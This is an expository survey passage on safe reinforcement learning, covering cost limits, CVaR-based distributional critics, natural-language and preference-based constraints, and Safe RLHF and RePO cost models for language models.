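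Ray and colleagues make the point more formally, noting that no formula gives the right penalty for a desired level of safety before training. When Achiam and colleagues gave their four-legged robot a fixed penalty, a weight of 1 led to enormous costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. A weight that works for one task may also fail on another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a range of fixed multipliers to find the largest that kept the return above 75% of what the agent earned without a penalty. That multiplier was 1 in a small grid world, 10 for Car and 30 for Point, although Car and Point had the same kind of task.

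A limit also suits safety requirements because making a machine safer often brings little benefit once it is safe enough. Under a constraint, the agent has no incentive to reduce cost further once it meets the limit, whereas under a fixed penalty it keeps giving up return for smaller and smaller reductions. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that costs carry over to new tasks better than rewards do. For example, a rule against hitting people is relevant whatever the robot is building.

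This is a good argument for choosing the limit first, but any limit still implies an exchange rate between return and contacts. At the hospital's limit of 0.02 contacts, the multiplier that minimises g is about 1.39, so raising the limit by 0.01 would raise the best possible return by about 0.014. A designer who sets a limit accepts such a rate without knowing it, so it is worth checking the multiplier after training.

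Some critics make a more basic objection, that a constraint may only move the problem of specifying what people want, because designers can write bad cost functions just as they write bad reward functions. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost. Researchers have since trained such cost models for language models. But a learned cost can still omit a harm, just as the hand-written cost in the goal task omits hitting the vase.

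### Where the number 25 comes from

Ray and colleagues describe the limit as a number that a person chooses. The objects in the environment, such as vases and gremlins, don't determine that it should be 25, but later papers have kept that value. *CRAX* calls an agent safe if its cost is below 25. *SGPC* (2026), which tests a new constrained method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, also uses 25 by default but adds limits of 15 and 5.

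An arbitrary limit does little harm when comparing algorithms, as long as everyone uses the same one. It becomes a problem if readers take "met the constraint" to mean that a robot is safe. In a real application, the limit should come from outside the learning problem, for example from the traffic safety standards that OpenAI mentions for its car. Where no such standard exists, reporting results at several limits at least shows how much return the agent gives up for each level of safety.

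### Averages and bad runs

The limit applies to the average cost over runs. If a policy is safe throughout 39 of 40 runs but is in contact with something at all 1,000 steps of the other run, its average cost is 25, which meets the limit.

Trained agents can show a milder form of this pattern. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) evaluated PPO-Lagrangian on a driving task from another benchmark, Bullet Safety-Gym, over six training runs with 200 test runs each. The cost was within the limit in about four out of five test runs, but it was more than four times the limit in 13.2% of all test runs, and these accounted for most of the violations. The mean cost, 36.1, does not show this split.

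Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a total cost also does not separate rare severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose a measure based on the number of consecutive unsafe steps, which would distinguish 25 brief touches from one long push. This helps when longer contact is worse, but a serious crash can last only one step.

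The designer can keep the cost signal and replace the limit on average cost with a chance constraint or a limit on the average cost of the worst runs. Both still need many runs to estimate what happens in the rare bad ones.

### Harm during training

Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps. An agent that met the limit on average throughout training could make unsafe contact in 250,000 of those steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, which raises the figure to 2.5 million. These contacts harm nobody in a simulator, but a hospital could not accept even a small fraction of them.

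Ray and colleagues report the average cost over all of training as well as the final policy's results, because they want constraints to hold while the agent learns. The Lagrangian method does not guarantee this, since only the policy at convergence is supposed to meet the limit. CPO is designed to meet the limit throughout training, but it exceeded the limit on nearly all the benchmark's tasks. Ray and colleagues concede that standard methods which learn without a model and discard old data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

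They expect more from methods that remember past experience or learn a model. SMBPO, which learns from imagined failures, is an example. Training in simulation avoids the harm, but only as far as the simulation is accurate. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym partly because they doubted that simulators would be good enough for complex systems and for work with people.

### Constraints at every step

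A stricter answer to both the bad runs and the harm in training is to require

c(s, a) ≤ d at every step

with no averaging over time or over runs. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count such constraints among the most common in real applications and among the hardest for a learning agent. Kushwaha and colleagues give several examples. A robot arm must never exceed its torque limit, because doing so once can break it. A car must always keep a minimum distance from obstacles, and a drone must stay between a lowest and a highest altitude.

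Designers often enforce these rules outside the policy. In 2018, Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed a safety layer that replaces an action, if necessary, with the closest one it predicts to be safe. If the hospital robot's policy selects a speed of 1.5 metres per second next to a patient and the limit there is 0.5, the robot drives at 0.5. The layer can work from the start of training, when the policy is still bad. However, it needs reliable predictions of what each action will do, and the designer has to supply that knowledge or collect it safely.

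Looking one step ahead is also not always enough, because the filter has no safe action in an irrecoverable state. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for planning the motion of self-driving cars, handles this with a multiplier that depends on the state. In theory, the multiplier is zero where the constraint has no effect, finite where the car is at the edge of safety, and infinite where no policy can satisfy the constraint. In practice, a network learns these values, and any value above a chosen threshold is treated as infinite.

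A rule of this kind can also be expressed as an error state. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest sending the agent to a permanent failure state, with a heavy penalty, at the first violation. Like the strict definitions of Hans and colleagues, such a rule permits no action if every action carries some risk.

### What a cost signal assumes

A cost signal requires measuring harm at the step when it happens. A simulator can immediately detect that a wheel has touched a vase. A hospital robot may need a sensor to detect a foot, and no sensor will detect during the trip that the robot has carried an infection from one ward to another.

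Using a single total also assumes that harms can be added together. In Safety Gym, a step inside a painted circle has the same cost as a step pushing a fragile object, and touching two objects at once has the same cost as touching one. The software reports a separate cost for each kind of object, so a designer could limit each one separately, but Ray and colleagues combined them all into one. In the hospital, bumping a trolley and bumping a patient would count against the same limit. Weights could correct this, but the designer would then have to decide how much each harm matters relative to the others, which is much like weighing reward against harm, the decision the limit was meant to avoid.

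Finally, a positive limit means that some harm is acceptable. A designer who accepts no harm can set d = 0. Since costs are never negative, an average of zero requires that practically no run has any cost. The update for the multiplier then becomes λ ← λ + ηJ_c, which can raise the penalty for harm but never lower it. If every route to the ward carries a slight risk of contact, the penalty keeps rising for as long as the robot makes deliveries, until staying in the pharmacy is the best policy.

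## Danger in the worst cases of cost: the distributional safety critic

A limit on average cost allows a policy that is safe in most runs and disastrous in a few. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) presents Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, an algorithm that instead limits the average cost of the worst runs. A longer paper, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), extends this work.

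Villalobos-Arias and colleagues cite the 2022 work as an example of risk as randomness in the environment. It is equally an example of cost signals, because the random quantity is the total cost rather than the return. The risk-averse criteria preferred the waiting-room route, but if each trip there has a cost of 1, the worst trips also have an average cost of 1, and any limit below 1 rules the route out.

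### The average of the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of runs. Suppose the robot makes no contact on 80% of trips, 10 contacts on 15% and 100 contacts on 5%. The mean is 6.5. The worst tenth of trips consists of the 5% with 100 contacts and another 5% with 10, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 55. The general formula for a total cost C is

CVaR(α) = min over w of { w + E[max(C − w, 0)] / α }

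At w = 10 this gives 10 + (0.05 × 90)/0.1 = 55. This w is the value at risk, the cut-off where the worst tenth of trips begins. If the worst trips had 1,000 contacts instead of 100, the value at risk would still be 10, but CVaR would rise to 505. CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

A limit on CVaR also limits how often a run goes over. If CVaR(α) is at most d, fewer than a fraction α of runs can cost more than d, since otherwise the whole worst fraction would lie above d. A limit on the mean gives much weaker protection. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent can move or wait at each of two steps, and each move brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. With a limit of 1.95, an agent that moves with probability 0.9 has an expected cost of 1.8, but it exceeds the limit in 81% of runs. (It exceeds it by only 0.05, so the example is about how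 often a limit fails, not how badly.)

For error states, CVaR provides little information beyond the probability of failure. If a run can fail only once and does so with probability p, where p is below α, CVaR is p/α. Limiting CVaR to 0.02 at α = 0.1 is then the same as limiting the probability of failure to 0.002. CVaR provides more only when the amount of harm varies between runs.

### A critic that learns a distribution

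WCSAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), in which an actor network selects actions and a critic network estimates the return that follows. An earlier method, SAC-Lagrangian, adds a second critic, the safety critic, which estimates the expected total cost. WCSAC replaces it with a safety critic that learns the distribution of the total cost.

The 2021 version assumes a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, so it needs only a mean Q and a variance V, with a network for each. It learns the mean in the usual way, from the present cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step. If the state and action determine the present cost, the equation for the variance simplifies to

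V(s, a) = γ² × ( E[V(s′, a′)] + Var[Q(s′, a′)] )

The first term is the randomness still to come after the next step. The second measures how much the expected cost depends on where the agent ends up. CVaR then follows directly:

CVaR(α) = Q + k√V, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. The factor k is 0 at α = 1, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1.

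For the robot's trips, whose standard deviation is 21.7, the Gaussian formula is wrong in both directions:

| α | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 23.8 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 44.7 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 51.3 |

At α = 0.05 an agent with a limit of 60 would conclude that it was safe, although its worst trips average 100.

The 2022 version therefore learns quantiles. Its critic, an implicit quantile network, takes a fraction τ as an extra input and predicts the cost that a run stays below with probability τ. In training, underestimates have weight τ and overestimates have weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate, so the prediction rises until about 90% of the sampled costs lie below it. To estimate CVaR at α = 0.1, the algorithm averages the predictions for random values of τ between 0.9 and 1.

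### How the limit reaches the policy

The actor maximises the estimated return plus SAC's bonus for random choices, minus a multiplier λ times the estimated CVaR. The algorithm adjusts λ as in the Lagrangian method, but with CVaR in place of the mean cost.

Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if the CVaR of future cost is within the limit at every step. But the algorithm has only one λ, which is adjusted using the average CVaR over stored states, and this average can understate the risk. Suppose half of all layouts lead to 20 contacts for certain and the other half lead to none. The CVaR is 20 in each layout of the first half and 0 in each of the second, so the average CVaR is 10, but the worst half of all runs averages 20 contacts.

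The critic also discounts later costs, so the algorithm scales the limit down to match. This scaling assumes that cost builds up evenly over a run, which the paper concedes is not strictly correct.

### StaticEnv and the worst tenth

The first experiments used two navigation tasks built with Safety Gym. In StaticEnv, the Point robot starts at a random position and has to reach a fixed goal without crossing a fixed hazard. The limit was 15 unsafe steps per run. After 3 million steps of training, Yang and colleagues tested each method on 300 runs, 100 for each of three random seeds:

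| Method | Return | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO, limit on mean | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, limit on mean | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within the limit, but a tenth of its runs produced 99% of the cost. Those runs had far higher costs than the worst tenth of runs for SAC, which ignored cost. Each version of WCSAC met the limit at its own α, but only the version with α = 0.1 kept the cost of its worst tenth of runs below 15.

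The size of the gap is less certain than it looks in the table. The worst tenth is only 30 runs, and five in which the robot got stuck in the hazard could account for SAC-Lagrangian's figure. WCSAC with α = 0.9 is nearly risk-neutral, so it should behave much like SAC-Lagrangian, yet it had less than a third of the cost and a higher return. Differences between seeds may explain much of this discrepancy. The comparison between the three settings of WCSAC is more convincing, since both cost and return fall steadily as α decreases.

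### Spies and buttons

To test the Gaussian assumption, Yang and colleagues designed a game in which a spy goes on 100 missions. The agent chooses a level of boldness between 0 and 1 for each mission. Bolder missions bring more information, which is the reward, and leave more traces, which are the cost. Over 100 missions the total cost is roughly Gaussian, and both critics kept the worst tenth within the limit. In a second version, the spy has to retire after five missions unless the average reward so far is above 0.15, so total costs form two clusters. The quantile critic still met the limit at every α tested, but the Gaussian critic met it only when α was about 0.7 or higher.

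The researchers then used ten seeds and 1,000 test runs per method on StaticEnv and two standard Safety Gym tasks. In PointGoal the limit was 25:

| Method | Return | Mean cost | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 28.85 | 62.77 | 71.59 |
| CPO | 21.48 | 42.99 | 50.39 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.81 | 24.47 | 30.11 |
| Gaussian critic, α = 1 | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 |
| Gaussian critic, α = 0.5 | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 |
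| Quantile critic, α = 1 | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 |
| Quantile critic, α = 0.5 | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 |

The quantile critic with α = 0.5 was the only method that kept the worst half within the limit on all three tasks. Comparing it with the same critic at α = 1 isolates the effect of CVaR. Limiting the worst half narrowed the gap between it and the mean from 5.3 to 1.8, so it did more than lower the average. It also reduced the return by 40%. In CarButton, where a Car robot has to press the right buttons, the worst half had an average cost of 20.13, but the return was only 0.64, compared with 21.36 for SAC.

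The shape of the distribution cannot fully explain why the Gaussian critic failed. At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean, yet the mean cost in PointGoal with the Gaussian critic was still 40. The multiplier had settled at a small value, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the critic wrongly rated the policy as safe. They also suspect that learning quantiles helps exploration and prevents overfitting. If so, part of the quantile critic's advantage does not come from modelling the tail.

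Although the algorithm is named for the worst case, its strictest test on the two standard Safety Gym tasks limited the average cost of the worst half of runs to 25. A policy can meet that limit and still exceed a cost of 25 in almost half of its runs.

The same kind of critic can work with other constraints. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) also combines constraints with learned distributions, in a general model that allows various definitions of safety.

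### Splitting CVaR into steps

An expected cost is easy to minimise one step at a time, because the expected total is the present cost plus the expected cost from the next state. CVaR does not split up like this, since whether a run belongs to the worst tenth depends on the whole run. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed a way round the problem. They started from a result by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler for a fixed policy, which for the cost after the present step is

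CVaR(α) = max over ξ of E[ ξ(s′) × CVaR(αξ(s′), s′) ]

The weights ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. Suppose the robot is equally likely to enter a crowded or an empty corridor next, and the worst tenth of all runs happen in the crowded one. These are the worst fifth of the crowded runs, so ξ is 2 for the crowded corridor and 0 for the empty one, and the level for the crowded corridor changes from 0.1 to 0.2.

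Chow and colleagues made the current level part of the state and had the agent choose the best action for each combination of state and level. They interpolated between a finite number of levels and claimed that the method could find optimal policies for all values of α at once.

They also proved that CVaR is a form of robustness to model errors. Suppose an imaginary opponent can change the transition probabilities at each step, but cannot make any run more than 1/α times as likely as it was. CVaR(α) is the highest expected cost that the opponent can cause. With α = 0.1, the opponent can raise the probability of the robot's 100-contact trips from 5% to 50% and that of its 10-contact trips from 15% to 50%. The mean is then 55 contacts, which equals the CVaR(0.1) of the original trips.

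### Where the split fails

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the method does not always find the best policy. Its counter-example has only one decision. A run starts in state A or B with equal probability. B always gives a return of 10. In A, the agent chooses between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise. The aim is to maximise the average of the worst half of returns.

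If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of the runs are those from A, and they average 0. If it gambles, the worst half includes all the losses of 50 and some of the gains of 10, and averages −14. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the step-by-step method gives 4.

The error arises because the formula lets the agent choose its action after an opponent decides how much of the worst half comes from A. If all of it does, the level in A becomes 1, and the agent takes the gamble, whose mean is 40. If little of it does, the agent takes the certain 0. The opponent's best choice against these responses is 60%, which gives 4. But a real policy has to fix its action in A first, and the opponent can then choose the worst split for that action. Using more levels does not remove the error. The formula remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy, which Hau and colleagues suggest is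 why earlier researchers missed the problem.

Their criticism does not apply to methods that add the running total to the state. For a fixed w, minimising E[max(C − w, 0)] is an ordinary problem once the agent knows how much cost it has already incurred, and the designer can then search for the best w. Researchers have often considered the extra continuous variable inefficient. Hau and colleagues nevertheless suggest these methods as an alternative, and they prove that a similar split into levels does work for value at risk. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) instead searches for a policy directly, with algorithms that converge to at least locally optimal policies.

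A designer can also reapply a risk measure at each step, as in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020). This keeps the agent's plans consistent over time, but Chow and colleagues call it very conservative because it assumes the worst can happen at every step.

More recent work has not fixed the split into levels, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) treats the split's limitations as fundamental. The 2026 work on chance constraints with Bellman distributional certificates keeps track of the run so far, which is closer to what Hau and colleagues suggest.

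WCSAC avoids the faulty step by learning the cost distribution of its current policy and calculating CVaR from that. But it doesn't solve the original problem either. Unless the designer adds the accumulated cost to the state, a robot that has already made 24 contacts faces the same limit on future cost as one that has made none. Yang and colleagues do not prove that their algorithm converges.

### Estimating rare costs

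A critic can learn the tail of the cost distribution only if bad runs occur often enough in its data. Suppose a crash occurs in one run in a thousand and adds 1,000 to the cost. Such crashes would contribute about 10 to CVaR at α = 0.1. PointGoal and CarButton agents trained for 4.5 million steps, or about 4,500 full runs, so their data would include four or five such crashes, most of them under earlier policies. In the spy game, even the quantile critic controlled the worst runs less precisely as α decreased.

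The randomness in deployment also has to resemble that in training, though Chow and colleagues' result allows some difference. If the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is within the limit, the expected cost stays within it even when the crash becomes ten times as likely, at one in a hundred. If a wet floor raises the probability to one in twenty, the guarantee no longer holds. If the simulator has no wet floors at all, the crash has probability zero, and the opponent can't raise that by multiplying it.

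The learned distribution covers aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance. The critic may therefore predict a low cost with little spread in a corridor the robot has never entered. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot ensure safety during training, and suggest using epistemic uncertainty to address this in future work.

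## Danger as people describe it: written constraints, marked states and learned cost models

In Safety Gym, the simulator detects every step inside a hazard and computes the cost. A nurse who works alongside the hospital robot knows of other dangers that no simulator detects, such as the corridor where patients are learning to walk again. She probably cannot write a cost function, but she can describe the danger in a sentence or say which of two moves is dangerous. Several research groups have built methods that learn from these kinds of descriptions and judgments.

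### From a sentence to a mask and a budget

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020; not the WCSAC team) gave an agent its constraint in English. One example is "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". To write this as a formula, a designer has to count the steps the agent spends in lava before it reaches water, and require that count to be zero.

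Their test environment, HazardWorld, includes a grid of 13 × 13 squares with patches of lava, water and grass. The agent sees the 7 × 7 squares around it and earns reward by collecting a ball, a box and a key. Crowdworkers wrote 984 sentences for the grid that constrain where the agent may go. Some limit how often it may enter a kind of square, others set a minimum distance, and others forbid something only after an earlier event, such as walking on water after walking on grass. Each step onto a forbidden square has a cost of 1.

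One of the agent's two networks, the constraint interpreter, takes in the sentence and the agent's view and produces a mask and a budget. The mask is a grid the same size as the view, with a 1 on every square the sentence concerns and a 0 elsewhere. The budget h is the number of visits the sentence allows. The algorithm combines these into a second mask, in which each marked square contains the cost so far minus h. If a sentence allows five steps on lava and the agent has taken three, every lava square in view contains −2. After seven steps, it would contain +2. The interpreter also has a memory for constraints that depend on earlier events, so it can, for example, mark water only after the agent has walked on grass.

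The policy network takes both masks and the view as input and picks an action. In the first stage of training, the agent moves at random while the interpreter learns to predict the true mask and budget for each sentence, which the environment supplies. In the second stage, the policy learns with an algorithm for constrained MDPs, using the interpreter's predicted costs instead of the true ones. When Yang and colleagues trained both networks at once, the policy learned from masks that were still wrong.

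Yang and colleagues tested the agent with 197 new sentences, new maps and a changed reward, under which the key was worth −3 instead of 3. The agent could train on the new task, but the environment no longer reported costs, so its only information about the danger came from the interpreter. They mainly compared it with a single network that received the sentence and the view without an interpreter. Across the grid and a robot version built on Safety Gym, they report up to 11 times the reward of existing approaches and up to 1.8 times fewer violations. The first ratio is less impressive because the single network often earned little reward. The agent could also follow several sentences at once after training on one at a time, because the algorithm adds their masks together.

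This is good evidence for keeping the interpreter separate from the policy, but weaker evidence that people can point out a danger the designer has overlooked. The researchers told each crowdworker which object to avoid and what the budget, distance or earlier event was, and the worker put this into words. Every sentence therefore described a cost function that already existed, and the interpreter learned from the correct masks, which don't exist for the nurse's corridor. The random policy also had to break the constraints to produce examples of violations, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

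A follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), does not use true costs. It turns the agent's observations into text and uses pre-trained language models to predict whether the agent has violated the constraint. The paper suggests that this predictor can mistake risky but safe actions for violations, which makes the policy more cautious. Wachi, Shen and Sui do not include natural language among the seven mathematical types of constraint they compare in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but they consider it promising for real systems now that language models have improved so much.

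### A warning with each preference

People can often recognise a dangerous move without being able to state a rule for it. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022) rely on this ability in *How to Train Your Agent*. Their agent must cross a small island in a grid world to reach a goal. A step into the water ends the run and counts as a death. The agent has no reward signal or list of error states. Before it moves, it may propose two actions to a person, who says which is better or that they are equal. The person also gives a justification, which is "warning" if at least one of the actions leads to a death.

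The justification changes the label μ that the agent learns from. If the person prefers the first action and both are safe, μ is 0.75. If the person prefers it because the other one is fatal, μ is 1. The agent adjusts its policy π so that

π(first) / (π(first) + π(second)) = μ

With μ = 0.75, the agent takes the preferred action three times as often as the other. With μ = 1, the probability of the fatal action shrinks towards zero. Earlier methods used only the labels 0, 0.5 and 1, so an agent learned to avoid a slow but safe move as firmly as a fatal one.

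After a warning, the agent also asks about other actions it could have taken, which helps when both of its proposals were fatal. It becomes less likely to ask as it accumulates questions in the same state. With the strictest settings, the chance of a question is 0.95ⁿ after n earlier questions in that state, or about 60% after ten. When it does not ask, it takes the action it currently rates highest.

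The agent learns its policy directly from the answers. If it learned a reward first and then optimised that reward by trial and error, it would keep trying unsafe actions. The policy represents the water only by giving a low probability to the actions that lead into it. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues cite this work as an example of error states, but the agent never has a list of error states or an estimate of risk.

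| | Earlier method, preferences only | With warnings | With warnings and further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per training run | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Questions before acting | 26.3 | 31.1 | 25.9 |

These are averages over 1,000 simulated trials. A Q-learning agent, which asks a person nothing, died at least 20 times before it found the best route, so most of the improvement comes from asking a person at all. Warnings alone prevent a little under half of the few remaining deaths, and warnings with further questions prevent most of them. Eight participants also trained a small physical robot on the same layout, in about five minutes each.

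On the island, the person can see every square and the agent needs only about 26 answers. A hospital has far more situations, and the same researchers concede in a later paper that such methods struggle to scale because a person has to keep watch while the agent learns.

### Driving off the road in a learned simulation

In that later paper, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, presented in 2026, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues moved the questions into a simulation. They trained a neural network on 600 recorded drives in a car-racing game until it could imitate the game. A person then drove in this imitation for about five minutes and deliberately left the road at times. The algorithm cut the drives into short clips and showed them in pairs. The person said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better.

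A reward model learns from these answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, in which the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

σ(R(A) − R(B)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where R is the total predicted reward of a clip. A label of 0.75 asks for a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. A label of 1 keeps pushing the difference up for as long as training continues. A warning therefore works much like a failure penalty, except that the training process determines its size.

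To drive in the actual game, the car uses the imitation to predict where its actions would lead and picks those with the highest predicted reward. After 500 questions, which took 66 minutes to answer, the car spent almost none of its steps on the grass, compared with 6.3% when the reward model ignored the justifications. Its average return fell from 2,423 to 2,097 because it slowed down for bends. Each setting had ten test drives, but the differences were statistically significant. A conventional agent that learned in the game itself, with access to the true reward, reached a return of about 2,800 after thousands of unsafe steps.

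The researchers also added potholes and other cars and gave each danger its own weight. When they reduced the weight for hitting cars, the agent also hit more potholes, since collisions often pushed it into one. A designer who weights dangers separately has to watch for links between them.

During training, all the off-road driving took place in the imitation, which can include grass only because some of the recorded drives went there. For a danger nobody should try, such as a cliff, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest treating the area near it as unsafe and recording that instead. They also need people who understand the task well enough to drive in the simulation.

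### Two judgements on every answer

Recognising harm in a written answer takes more judgement than seeing a car drive onto the grass. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a run is one answer.

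If someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. A labeller who can give only one overall preference has to weigh helpfulness against harm without recording how. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked labellers to judge helpfulness and harm separately, and treated harm as a cost with a limit. They describe their method as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

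Their labellers first marked each answer on its own as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. The labellers then compared answers to the same prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harm. The safety label and the harm comparison are both useful, because two answers can both be unsafe while one is much worse.

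The labelling method comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset in which a learned helpfulness score did not correlate significantly with the safe or unsafe label. So a reward model trained only on helpfulness provides little information about harm.

### Where the cost model puts zero

The comparisons by helpfulness train a reward model R. The comparisons by harm and the safety labels together train a cost model C, which assigns a number to each answer. For one pair of answers, its loss is

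−log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s₁ × C(worse)) − log σ(s₂ × C(better))

where "worse" is the more harmful answer. The numbers s₁ and s₂ are the safety labels of the worse and the better answer, +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The comparison term is small when the worse answer has the higher cost. Each of the other two terms is small when the answer's cost has the same sign as its label.

Suppose the worse answer is unsafe and has a cost of 2, while the better one is safe and has a cost of −3. The three terms are 0.007, 0.127 and 0.049, for a loss of 0.18. If the model raised both costs by 5, it would still rank the answers correctly and by the same margin, but the safe answer would now have a cost of 2 and the loss would rise to 2.13. The safety labels therefore set the zero point, which comparisons alone would leave arbitrary.

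A positive cost therefore means the model predicts that the answer is unsafe, and a negative cost means it predicts that the answer is safe. σ(C) is roughly the predicted probability that a labeller would mark the answer as unsafe. It is 50% at a cost of 0, 88% at 2 and 5% at −3.

Dai and colleagues also tried taking the cost from a classifier trained only to separate safe from unsafe answers. This reduced harm much less, which suggests that the comparisons provide useful information about how harmful an answer is.

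### A limit on the average answer

Dai and colleagues wanted the language model to

maximise E[R] subject to C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer

They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced the constraint with one on the average:

E[C] + d ≤ 0

The constant d is a safety margin. They set it to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in later rounds, when the average cost had to be −3 or less. They used the Lagrangian method to train the language model to maximise (R − λC)/(1 + λ). As is usual in RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before this training.

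The researchers compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. The lowest two and the highest three improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The middle values, 1 and 2, did not improve the model as much as the adjustable multiplier did.

### Three rounds in 2023

The experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model that often gave harmful answers. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote answers, people labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and cost model before fine-tuning the language model. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts to provoke harmful answers and added the successful ones to the training data.

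Labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, rating it 364 points higher on Elo, a score based on pairwise comparisons. On the usual scale, that means winning about 89% of comparisons. When the researchers instead applied conventional RLHF with a single preference to the first-round answers, helpfulness also improved considerably, but harmlessness improved much less.

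This was a large change for its time, and the comparison with conventional RLHF suggests that separate labels contributed to it. But the evaluation prompts resembled the training prompts, and the evaluation set included a tenth of each round's attack prompts. The labellers also applied the standard that the cost model had learned. The 2.45% therefore measures how well one early, small model met its labellers' standard on familiar kinds of request.

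### Very safe answers that offset harmful ones

In Safety Gym, the cost of a step is never negative. Wachi and colleagues also assume this in their survey and note that their theory depends on it. Safe RLHF's cost model, however, gives harmless answers a negative cost, so under a limit of zero, the negative cost of a very safe answer can offset the positive cost of a harmful one.

When safe answers offset harmful ones in the average cost, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although one of its two answers is harmful.

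This also happens in trained models. When Peng and colleagues evaluated a released Safe RLHF model, its average cost was −12.5, far below zero, but the same cost model still rated 9.4% of its answers as harmful. In another experiment, they started from a model whose average cost already met the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make it safer. This is expected with the Lagrangian method, because λ falls once a model meets the limit and training then concentrates on helpfulness. A larger margin d would require a lower average, but the model could achieve that by making its safe answers even safer.

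Their solution is to replace the cost with

max(C, 0)

An answer with a cost of −10 now counts as 0, while an answer with a cost of 5 still counts as 5, so the average in the example becomes 2.5, which is over the limit. Because no negative costs remain to offset the positive ones, a limit of zero on the average restores the constraint Dai and colleagues started from, which applied to every answer.

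The algorithm, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), sorts each batch of answers by the sign of their cost. Training uses the safe answers only to make the model more helpful. For the unsafe ones, it weighs helpfulness against harm with a multiplier λ. As with any cost limit of zero, λ can only rise, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
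|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

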